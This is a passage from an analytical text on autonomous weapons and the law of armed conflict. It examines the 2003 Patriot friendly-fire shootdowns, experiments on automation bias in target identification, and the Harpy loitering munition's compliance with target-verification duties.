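| IFF codes | Programmable | The battery, once it had received them |
| Automatic or semi-automatic mode | Programmable | The battery, under its commanders' orders |
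| Launchers on standby or ready | Programmable | The battery, on the battalion's order |
| Rules of engagement | An order, outside the weapon | Higher command |

### The Tornado, 22 March

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Ground crew had tested its encrypted IFF, called Mode 4, before it started its engines and found it working. An RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault either. Yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any IFF challenge during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that might not have shown in the cockpit. The navigator had checked the switches at the proper times, so the crew had no reason to follow the procedures for an aircraft without IFF.

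As the Tornado began its descent towards the base, its flight path met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A battery crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. The system sent an IFF challenge and received no reply, and the crew fired. The Patriot missile struck the Tornado at 17,938 feet at 23:48 GMT (02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait).

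The RAF board of inquiry concluded that the crew had about one minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado changed course. A later Army report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), gives the decision time as under ten seconds. The board's figure is better supported, since its members had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, while Hawley mentions the shorter time only in passing. The difference matters because a crew can ask somebody else within a minute but can do little in ten seconds except accept or reject what is on the screen.

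According to the board, a person decided to launch. Patriot was therefore informing a human decision, the second of the three uses that the United States later distinguished. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence. BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006) reports that a British coroner nevertheless called the navigator's death "entirely avoidable". Both findings can be right, because most of what would have saved the Tornado was beyond the battery crew's control.

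### The F/A-18, 2 April

The second loss followed from a precaution that commanders took after the loss of the Tornado. According to Hawley, they wanted targets checked again before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. In that state, a battery keeps tracking and classifying objects but cannot fire until somebody returns a launcher to ready.

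Just after midnight on 2 April, two F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened next, based on Central Command's summary. One battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion command post, which designated the aircraft's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the fighting, also classed it as a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. These reports made everyone more confident that the aircraft was a missile.

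The radars should have added less confidence than they did, because they were of the same type and ran similar software. They could therefore make the same mistake together, much as the M85's two mechanisms could fail together.

The battery near the front was Echo Battery. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had travelled with its battalion before the invasion and later pieced together the last moments from unnamed Army sources in *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004). In his account, the screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on Echo's own position. With seconds left, an officer at the command post told Echo to bring its launchers up. One display in the control station would have shown whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft, but the battery had fired two missiles before anyone could check it. The crew saw the target disappear and celebrated.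 The exact times are unknown because none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

Accounts of the order differ. According to Central Command's summary, the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley writes that the post's tactical director said only "Bring your launchers to ready", either not knowing or forgetting that in automatic mode the first available launcher would then fire. Hawley's version is probably closer to what happened, because Hawley's team had read documents from the official inquiries and Riggs's sources describe much the same sequence. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators also found violations of standard launch procedures, though the published summary did not specify them.

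If Hawley is right, nobody decided to fire at that object. Each setting was defensible alone, standby as a precaution and automatic mode because it gave the battery a chance against a real ballistic missile. Together, they meant that an order to get ready made the battery fire. Testing each setting separately would not have revealed this, so a commander who changes one setting has to consider how it interacts with the others.

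It is also unclear what the radar had detected. According to Central Command, operators mistook the aircraft for a missile. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference had created a track where there was no object. In this account, the Patriot missile flew there, switched on its seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby.

About 100 miles to the south, the crew of another battery then saw the symbol for the second F/A-18 change to a missile. They had more time, and Riggs reports that the officers waited and looked at the flight data even though they had orders to launch. The next day, Echo's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with its command post. Echo had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire.

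### Where each fault lay

The classification criteria were badly chosen. They were set to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the RAF board thought they should have been much narrower, reflecting what Iraq was known to have. Broad criteria make sense when an army does not know whom it will fight next, but by March 2003 the army knew it would be Iraq. The crews could hardly have spotted or corrected the problem, though. An Army information paper from that September (Douglas 2003, in *Operation Iraqi Freedom*) describes general knowledge of Patriot's initialisation data, where they came from and how they affected the air battle as "minimal".

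The problems with *identification equipment* had several causes. The Tornado's broken transponder was part of the situation the battery faced. The missing codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted IFF that all coalition aircraft were using, were a matter of settings, because the battery had not loaded them. Nobody knows whether Mode 1 would have worked on the Tornado that night, and the board of inquiry said only that the missing codes made the accident more likely. A known weakness in a fixed feature, Mode 4, underlay both problems. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

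The *isolation of the battery* that shot down the Tornado was part of the situation. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this autonomous operation, meaning that the battery was working largely alone, whatever mode its software was in. The crew would probably have recognised a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working if they had had a wider picture of the airspace. The isolation probably also made it harder to obtain the Mode 1 codes.

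Commanders could have kept the battery back, or restricted what it could fire at until its equipment arrived, but either would have left ground troops with less protection while the Army was expecting missiles with chemical warheads. The Tornado's return route was easier to change. The aircraft followed the published speeds and heights, but whoever wrote them had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

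Higher command set the *rules of engagement*. These let a crew fire in self-defence at anything that met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so they added no check against a mistake in the criteria. The board found the rules not robust enough for that reason. Requiring outside confirmation would have been safer for aircraft but more dangerous for the crew, since a real anti-radiation missile might have arrived before the confirmation.

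*Training* shaped what the crews believed about the system. According to the Ministry of Defence, the Army taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust Patriot, and had them practise on generic threats instead of false alarms. Hawley found that operational tests had already shown that the software tended to misclassify tracks, but that this finding had not reached the training courses. The Army's inquiry criticised "rote drills". The crews' false belief about the system therefore came from the Army, and Hawley objected when the inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case. Central Command eventually decided against disciplinary action.

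A third incident shows how strong this trust was. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that one crew took cover and left their Patriot running automatically. Its radar misidentified an American F-16 as an enemy and targeted it. The F-16's pilot fired on the battery, but no one was hurt.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

All of these faults mattered more because there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft. In about 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile. It thought Patriot's largely automatic way of operating was suited to a heavy missile attack but poorly suited to this war.

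American Patriots engaged only 11 targets, and two of them, or 18 per cent, were friendly aircraft. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about one in 20,000, which would look superb in a test report. But as with the invented recogniser in the motorway corridor, real targets were so rare that even a low error rate made a large share of the engagements mistaken. The software also erred more often than one in 20,000, because crews held their fire on many other false tracks, which Riggs puts in the hundreds.

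Judging the system by its errors alone would be unfair. Patriot probably destroyed all nine missiles, and none of them caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. A commander who had switched every battery to manual might have lost far more than three people.

Still, commanders could have known a good deal before the first shot. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told Government Executive that tests since the early 1990s had revealed communications problems in telling friend from foe. A battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody told units in Kuwait. At a command post in Kuwait, Riggs saw an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting not to shoot. Soldiers there said they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. The warnings from Jordan and Kuwait came from the region where the Army was about to use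 Patriot, so they were better evidence for this decision than any test-range average.

Several precautions would have taken little effort. Planners could have routed returning aircraft around the batteries, air bases could have checked each transponder again after take-off, and headquarters could have warned every crew and pilot about the false tracks. Work says that the people who authorise or operate such a weapon need enough information about its expected performance and the context of its use. In 2003, different people held much of that information but did not share it.

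### Why Phalanx is easier to rely on

Phalanx is a radar-directed gun that many warships carry as a last defence against missiles. Like Patriot, it can detect, track and fire without further human action once its crew has switched it to automatic. It has even less time to react than Patriot, and its software is no better at identifying objects. Its use is easier to justify because of where and when it fires.

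The gun reaches only a mile or so from the ship. On the open sea in wartime, very little except a missile flies fast and straight at a warship within that range, much as in the American example of a system that protects a tank from rockets. Rounds that miss usually fall into empty water. The crew also knows when its own helicopters are due and can switch the gun off for them. These conditions may not hold in a busy harbour, beside an airport or among friendly aircraft, so a commander would need to reassess the same gun and settings there.

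Being at sea does not by itself keep a weapon from hitting friendly aircraft. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 from a nearby carrier (Seck, *Five minutes of chaos*). A cruiser's missiles reach far into airspace that its own side is using, so its situation is more like Patriot's than the gun's.

### What the Army changed

The first remedy was too restrictive. After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that the order in effect made Patriot unusable, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get authorisation. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the restriction was never tested.

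The lasting changes were more sensible. By December 2004 the Army had given battalion command posts satellite radios and improved the software that classifies and identifies tracks, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). The Army later added false alarms like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews how to question the system's output.

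The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control. This is reasonable, since the southern battery spared the second F/A-18 by looking at the data, but Hawley doubts that it is enough. People are bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in when it is wrong. An Army general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. If a crew lacks the training to judge the system's recommendation, the system is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to. In 2006, the Army tested new Patriot software with an extra team at the battalion command post to supervise engagements, but Hawley judged that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still far too frequent.

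## Experiments on how far people follow a machine

Hawley's doubts about Patriot's supervisors apply to any weapon that relies on a person to catch its mistakes. Such a person is a useful precaution only if they accept the machine's output when it is right and stop it when it is wrong. The Patriot crews followed a machine that was wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake and shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Researchers use the term algorithm aversion for distrust of a machine despite good evidence that it is reliable.

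Under the American test, operators are expected to give a machine's assessment appropriate weight. Experiments can show whether people do this, because the experimenter knows when the machine is wrong.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten real ones, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then gave its own identification, and participants could switch to it or keep their first answer.

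The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right or wrong. For comparison, some rounds had no advice.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The adviser would have contradicted them in only about half of those rounds, so if hardly anyone changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, people changed their answers in nearly half of the disagreements.

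It is harder to tell whether this was a mistake. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone that bad at a task has good reason to listen to anybody who claims to be trained for it. Participants with a perfect practice score switched to the AI's answer 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got every practice round wrong.

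People with a moderate knowledge of AI were the most likely to follow its advice. Horowitz and Kahn combined quiz answers, familiarity and experience into one index. They estimated that people at the bottom of the index switched answers on the AI's advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent in the middle and 16 per cent at the top. They explain the peak by suggesting that beginners know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to know its limits. The estimate for the top of the index rests on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

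There is also some evidence on whether people switch at the right times. Horowitz and Kahn looked at participants who had done badly during practice, and at the switches that either corrected a mistake or created one. Among those who knew least about AI, about 50 per cent of these switches were corrections, roughly what they would have achieved by always following a random adviser. Among those who knew most, nearly 70 per cent were. The more knowledgeable group had apparently learned to treat the advice as a reason to reconsider what they had seen.

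### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds and the survey group in 9.0 per cent, apparently including rounds in which the AI was right. For wrong advice alone, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the survey group 18.2 per cent.

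The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 per cent of rounds for the cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. This result probably means very little. According to the paper, the comparison covers only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. But it includes 516 rounds for the cadets, almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which they received any AI advice. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched, so a cadet who was right from the start and whose answer the AI agreed with would apparently count as having rejected correct advice. Because half of the advice was correct, any group that seldom switches would then score a little under 50 per cent.

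The paper also reports switching rates inconsistently. In its summary statistics, cadets switched in 14 per cent of rounds and the public in 23 per cent, but its text gives about half those rates. Cadets probably did resist wrong advice better than the public, since both the counts and the statistical model show this.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain why West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public. But the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the public took the survey in 2022, before most of them had used a chatbot. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right compared with the public's 52 per cent. The difference in following wrong advice remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but neither factor predicted who would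 follow it. If learning about AI protected the cadets, one would expect the more knowledgeable participants within each group to follow wrong advice less often.

The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, and an officer with no better information should indeed respond this way. But the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one, so the cadets were responding to a label. A commander who is told that a weapon has been extensively tested is in much the same position until they see the results.

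### A robot that guessed

People deferred far more in two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol showing whether each place held enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they answered again. They then decided whether to fire a missile, having been reminded that mistakes could kill children.

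The robot's answers were random, but it had told participants only that it was fallible. When it disagreed with them, the 135 participants in the first experiment reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time, and the 423 in the second did so 67 per cent of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second, which is worse than guessing. Replacing the humanlike robot with a plain machine that displayed text made little difference.

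People gave way mostly when they were unsure, which would be sensible with a competent adviser, but they were wrong to assume the robot was one. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, although they never learned whether any of its answers were right. The stakes had some effect, since people were somewhat less willing to reverse a judgement that a place held civilians.

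Holbrook and colleagues did not test a human adviser, so their results may reflect deference to advice in general. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, suggests the same. In it, 62 US military cadets worked with either a robot or a human assistant in command exercises for three months, then judged how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. When the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 20 of 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of 21 with a human. The assistant then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again in the same questionnaire. Every cadet received advice, so some might have changed their answers without it.

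### Explanations, confidence scores and fatigue

An obvious remedy is to have the machine display its confidence. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested this with 131 students who chose uncrewed vehicles for 200 missions. A program recommended one of two plans and was right 75 per cent of the time. For about half of the students, it also displayed whether it was "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

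The confidence display brought no overall benefit. When confidence was low, students took longer and rejected more of both the wrong and the right recommendations, without getting better at telling them apart.

To see why that matters, suppose a machine identifies 100 vehicles as launchers, of which 80 are launchers and 20 are lorries. A warning makes the operator 10 percentage points more likely to reject any identification, whether right or wrong. The operator then spares two more lorries and lets eight more launchers go. Under the simple model of gain and harm used earlier for the American test, that is worthwhile only if hitting a lorry is more than four times as bad as missing a launcher. It may well be, but the operator could have achieved the same result by ignoring one identification in ten at random.

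Explanations worked better. In half of the missions, Tatasciore and colleagues also showed students which conditions the program had considered and how these would affect each plan. With this information, students used the recommendations more accurately, decided faster and found the work easier. The researchers note that in some earlier experiments explanations mainly made people agree more, and that in one they made people worse at spotting bad advice. An explanation helps only if it gives the operator something to check. Showing which features of a vehicle matched the target profile might help, provided that the operator has another view of the vehicle.

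The evidence on time pressure is weaker. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, people switched about 3 or 4 percentage points more often. But those rounds had both a shorter time limit and a better-hidden aircraft, so it is unclear which caused the change.

In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025), Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues tested fatigue under more realistic conditions. They studied 36 active-duty personnel whose job includes searching sonar images of the seabed for threats. The participants worked through four sessions of up to three hours while staying awake for more than 24 hours. In three of the sessions, software circled possible targets, making false alarms and misses at rates like those of equipment in service.

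Operators using the software detected targets about as accurately at the end as at the beginning. But their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right, and they trusted the software less although its performance had not changed. In real operations, others use these confidence ratings to decide what to send to confirm or destroy an object, so a tired operator's mistakes are harder for the next person to catch. Because the researchers tested the operators without the software only while they were rested, the steady detection rate does not show that the software protected them from fatigue.

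Smith and colleagues also measured the two errors separately, as the share of the software's false alarms that an operator accepts and the share of its correct cues that the operator rejects. A commander could ask for both figures for a particular crew, measured in an exercise that mixes false targets with real ones. They would be much better evidence that the crew supervises the software usefully than a training certificate.

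### What officers say they trust

More senior officers have taken part mainly in surveys. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each read nine descriptions of a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology. Nine features varied at random, including the technology's purpose and precision and how many civilians died. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

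| Change in the description | Effect on trust (0 to 1) | Same effect in points on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 | −1.2 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 | +0.4 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 | +0.4 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with people | −0.09 | −0.4 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 | +0.3 |
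| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 | +0.2 |

Trust fell further when a fully autonomous system was also used for strikes. Even so, trust in fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59 across all descriptions, above the midpoint. It made no clear difference whether China, Russia or an ally had adopted the same technology.

Civilian deaths mattered most to the officers, which is reassuring. But Lushenko measured what they said about a weapon whose precision and results they already knew, whereas a real commander has to find these out. The sample was also small and not representative. *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's summary of the research for the Modern War Institute, reports usable answers from nearly 100 officers. A month later, nearly 500 cadets from officer training programmes across the United States took the survey. The cadets trusted the technology more than the officers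 did and were more willing to accept false positives, particularly when the technology contributed most to the mission.

### From the experiment to combat

Like the participants in these experiments, Patriot's operators worked at screens. But the participants knew that nobody would die, and most of them, apart from Smith's sonar operators, had only just learned the task. More importantly, many of the machines in the experiments were wrong half of the time. A weapon in service is usually right, which can make its supervisors worse at catching its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reports that people followed more wrong advice when a machine's accuracy was constantly high than when it varied. The cadets' 8 per cent might therefore rise after months with a system that hardly ever fails.

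Stress might make people defer to a machine more or less, and the Patriot and Vincennes crews went in opposite directions. The experiments are good evidence that people tend to defer when they are unsure, and that a warning can make them reject good advice along with bad. But no one should use the experiments' percentages to estimate civilian harm.

If a missile searches for targets on its own, nobody sees its output before the strike, so the experiments apply to it only by analogy. The commander then decides whether to rely on the missile based on a test report, a briefing or the weapon's reputation, and can trust any of these too much or too little.

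### Heller's case against the ideal soldier

People's poor performance as supervisors raises the question of why they should be required at all. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and reliably does what they intended. Real soldiers are subject to biases, strong emotions and physical limits, especially in danger and uncertainty. Because sensors and software are improving quickly, Heller thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with IHL better than soldiers ever have.

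Heller is right about the comparison. Anyone who objects that a soldier would have recognised the lorry should be able to say how often soldiers recognise one at that distance and in that light. The experiments also support Heller's doubts about human supervision, since a person who changes a correct answer to match a robot's wrong guess makes the result worse.

But human error does not show that a machine is good enough. Heller's argument, like Jensen's against requiring human judgement, depends on tests in the conditions at hand. It also concerns future weapons, while a commander has to use the weapons available. The law requires all feasible precautions, not just the performance of an average soldier, so a missile that makes fewer mistakes than gunners may still need a smaller search area or a second check of the road.

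Human weakness also affects more than the final decision to fire. Heller points out that an autonomous weapon does not really decide anything, because it carries out targeting rules that people gave it. Those people have biases too, as do the testers who approve the weapon and the commander who launches it. The commander may also be under fire and lack the time that engineers and testers have to check one another's work.

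## Harpy: a weapon that searches for radars

The Harpy is a loitering munition, in effect a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead, that Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) builds to destroy the radars of enemy air defences. Nobody can accept or reject the target it finds before it strikes. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls it "fully autonomous" and claims more than 40 years of operational experience. In June 2026 IAI and the American company Palladyne AI formed a partnership to make and market the Harpy for the US Department of Defense, according to OECD's *Palladyne AI and IAI Partner to Produce AI-Enabled Loitering Munitions* (2026). Before the department could field it, the senior-level review under Directive 3000.09 would presumably apply, unless the deputy secretary waived it.

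### From launch to dive

Before launch, the crew programs the Harpy with a loitering area. The weapon launches from a canister on land or on a ship, flies to the area, and circles there while searching for radar emissions. It compares each emission with a stored library of hostile air-defence radar signatures. If it finds a match, it dives at the source and explodes. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the weapon aborts the attack.

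The product page of the American partner, Palladyne AI's *HARPY*, advertises missions of up to nine hours, by day or night and in any weather, and says a force can launch the weapon without knowing where the target is. That last feature is the main difference from the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radar emissions. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* explains that a person directs the HARM, which then has only a short flight in which to find its target. The difference depends partly on the missile's settings. Sari notes that if a user lets such a missile target any radar of a certain class within a search area, it begins to work like a Harpy.

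| Feature of Harpy | Kind | Consequence for the commander |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-radiation seeker | Fixed | The weapon cannot detect people or buildings that emit nothing |
| Warhead | Fixed | Determines the harm to people and things near the radar |
| Automatic abort | Fixed | Spares a radar that falls silent in time |
| Endurance of up to nine hours | Fixed maximum | Limits how old the commander's information can become |
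| Loitering area | Programmable | Determines which emitters the weapon may come across |
| Signature library | Can be either | Determines which emitters count as a match |
| Required closeness of match | Can be either | Trades false matches against missed radars |

The abort helps the enemy more than it protects civilians. An air-defence crew that suspects an attack knows to switch off its radar, but the staff of a civilian radar would probably not know that a weapon was diving at them and would keep transmitting.

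Neither the brochure nor the product page mentions a data link, a time limit that the user can set, or a self-destruct device for a Harpy that finds no target. Several of the ICRC's proposed limits depend on these features, so a commander would have to check for them in the weapon's manual or ask its engineers. In the brochure, the maker claims "unmatched mission success in combat" but gives no rate of false matches. As with the M85 bomblet, a commander would need to know what the maker counted and where.

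### Four steps of verification

Sari divides target verification into four steps. The attacker gathers information about a possible target, assesses how reliable that information is, and decides whether the target is a military objective that the attacker may lawfully strike. In the last step, which Sari calls individuation, the attacker confirms that what it is about to attack is the target it examined in the earlier steps.

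Article 57 expressly mentions only the legal classification. The other steps follow from the word "verify", since nobody can verify a claim without collecting evidence and testing it. In NATO's planning process, different people carry out the steps over days or weeks. Analysts assemble a file on the target, specialists check the intelligence, lawyers advise on the law and a commander approves the strike. All of them work from a description in the file. The crew that identifies the target just before firing is the first to connect that description to a real object.

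With a Harpy, the work divides roughly like this:

| Step | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Staff study the enemy's radars and the area | The seeker detects emissions |
| Assessing reliability | Engineers or staff build the library and set how close a match must be | The software compares each emission with the library |
| Classifying the target in law | The operator decides that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives | No new legal judgement |
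| Confirming the individual target | Impossible, because the weapon has not found a radar yet | The match singles out one emitter |

So the operator completes only the legal classification before launch, and only for a category of targets. Sari still considers the weapon's share of the work modest, because Harpy recognises a target by the hostile emission that defines the category and strikes as soon as it has a match, so it does not have to track a chosen target for long.

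The first reason goes a little too far. An emission can reveal what type of radar is transmitting, but not who owns it. Two enemies and a neutral neighbour may all have bought the same model from the same exporter. The judgement that a matching radar is hostile therefore depends on what the commander knows about the radars in the loitering area. The weapon cannot check whether that knowledge is still correct, and will attack a matching radar either way.

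### Why Sari thinks launch is too early

Sari's main argument is that the duty of verification attaches to the specific object under attack. Article 57 uses the phrase "the objectives to be attacked", and the ICRC's 1958 draft rules use similar wording. Courts have also looked at individual targets. In the Strugar case, about the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia looked for credible intelligence that the specific target was military and found none. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, the tribunal's appeal judges did not accept that the character of a whole zone could make attacks within it lawful. That ruling is relevant to a commander who sends a Harpy into "an air-defence zone".

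The Danish and Norwegian military manuals also say that putting a person or object on an approved target list does not fulfil the duty, because attackers must keep their information current. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit has moved elsewhere. Listing a type of radar in a weapon's library is even less specific than listing a particular building, so it does not fulfil the duty either.

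When the operator launches a Harpy, the operator has no specific radar to classify. Sari concludes that the operator cannot fully meet the duty when activating the weapon, and that the duty continues until the weapon has singled out its target.

#### What follows for the other precautions

Proportionality depends on verification, because nobody can properly estimate the civilian harm or the military advantage of a strike without knowing what the radar does and what is next to it. So Sari holds that the proportionality rule comes into play only after launch, once the weapon has chosen its target. Until then, for the same reason, nobody can finish choosing the means and methods that minimise harm. If a weapon ranks several possible targets, the duty to select the objective that endangers civilians least may also arise after launch.

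None of this excuses the people who launched the weapon. Sari describes three ways for them to comply:

- The weapon sends what it has detected to a person, who makes the remaining assessments. This slows the attack.
- The weapon makes the assessments itself. Sari doubts that current AI can make the value judgements that proportionality requires.
- The weapon breaks off whenever it detects a possible risk to civilians. This makes it much less useful, and it would still be hard to avoid every risk to civilian property.

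None of these options is available for a Harpy that works as its makers advertise. It is a fire-and-forget weapon, so it does not return the decision to a person. Its software matches signals and does not weigh harm. Its seeker detects only emissions, so a crowded building that emits nothing cannot cause it to break off an attack. The only remaining option is to launch it where a strike on any radar it might find would be proportionate. Sari does not apply the three options to Harpy in this way, but the result is very close to the ICRC's test.

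The argument about means also has a practical gap, because the commander chooses the Harpy before it finds a radar. A duty that becomes complete only when the Harpy finds one comes too late to affect the choice of weapon, so the commander has to choose based on a forecast of where the radars may be. The proportionality rule suggests the same approach, since it governs the decision to launch, which people make only once with a Harpy.

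### Testing Sari against the ICRC

In the ICRC's view, the whole legal assessment takes place when the weapon is activated, which it treats as the start of every attack the weapon makes. It holds that machines may perform technical tasks, but that people cannot delegate the judgement of whether an attack is lawful. Sari replies that technical tasks and legal judgement are hard to separate. When a Harpy compares a signal with its library, it performs a technical task that is also part of the legal duty to verify.

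Sari argues that if only people may make the legal determinations, and one of them can't be made until the weapon has found its target, then no autonomous weapon could comply with the law. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not. Sari concludes that the ICRC has to give up the claim that people can never delegate legal assessments to a machine.

The dilemma does not always hold, because a commander can verify every member of a small group of possible targets in advance without knowing which one the weapon will hit. If the commander knows that every emitter in the loitering area that could match the library is an enemy air-defence radar, then whichever one the Harpy attacks will be a military objective. The same reasoning works for proportionality if there are no civilians or civilian objects near any place where a radar could stand. In such an area, the ICRC's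 test can be met, with a human making all the judgements.

However, the commander's knowledge has to stay correct until the strike. Suppose each hour brings a 5 per cent chance of a relevant change, such as a new civilian emitter or a radar moving into a village. If the hours are independent, the chance of at least one change is 5 per cent in a one-hour mission and 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 per cent, in a nine-hour one. Sari's argument therefore gets stronger as the mission gets longer, because a check at launch goes from being good evidence about the radar the Harpy hits after ten minutes to poor evidence about one it hits after eight hours.

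The ICRC partly allows for this, since it also wants attackers to keep collecting information during an attack as far as feasible. Sari and the ICRC disagree mainly about machines that perform well. Sari would let a weapon carry out all four steps if it could verify targets reliably enough and if the military disadvantage of a human check would outweigh the benefit to civilians. Speed might matter against radars, because a crew that transmits for a minute may be silent again before anybody has studied an image. But if people could feasibly verify the target with more confidence than the machine, Sari thinks the law requires their involvement, other things being equal. The ICRC would keep the legal judgement with people however accurate the machine became.

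States had already divided along these lines by 2021. Boulanin and colleagues described one group that saw automating legal evaluations as a technical question, with an answer that depends on the target and the surroundings. The other group held that the law requires human value judgements however good the technology is. But both groups expected the user to foresee whether the weapon could have unlawful effects. For a commander about to launch a Harpy, that shared expectation matters more than the dispute because the weapon cannot assess those effects itself.

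### One launch, three problems

Suppose a commander wants to clear a way through enemy air defences for a group of aircraft, and plans to send one Harpy to search an area for up to nine hours. According to intelligence, the area contains several mobile air-defence radars, farms, a town and a small airport. The commander does not know which radar the weapon will find first.

#### A military radar beside a hospital

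One of the radars stands in a hospital car park. The Harpy would identify it correctly, and a military radar is a military objective wherever it stands. Even if every step of verification succeeded, the strike could still be unlawful, because the expected harm to patients and staff might be excessive.

Good maps help a great deal because hospitals rarely move. Staff can draw the loitering area to keep the weapon away from hospitals, but the commander has to know exactly what that setting controls. If it controls only where the Harpy circles, the weapon may still dive at an emitter outside the area. The commander would then need a margin between the area and any hospital as wide as the distance over which the weapon will pursue a signal. If the radar at the hospital is a different type from the others, and the unit can edit the library, staff could also remove that type for this mission.

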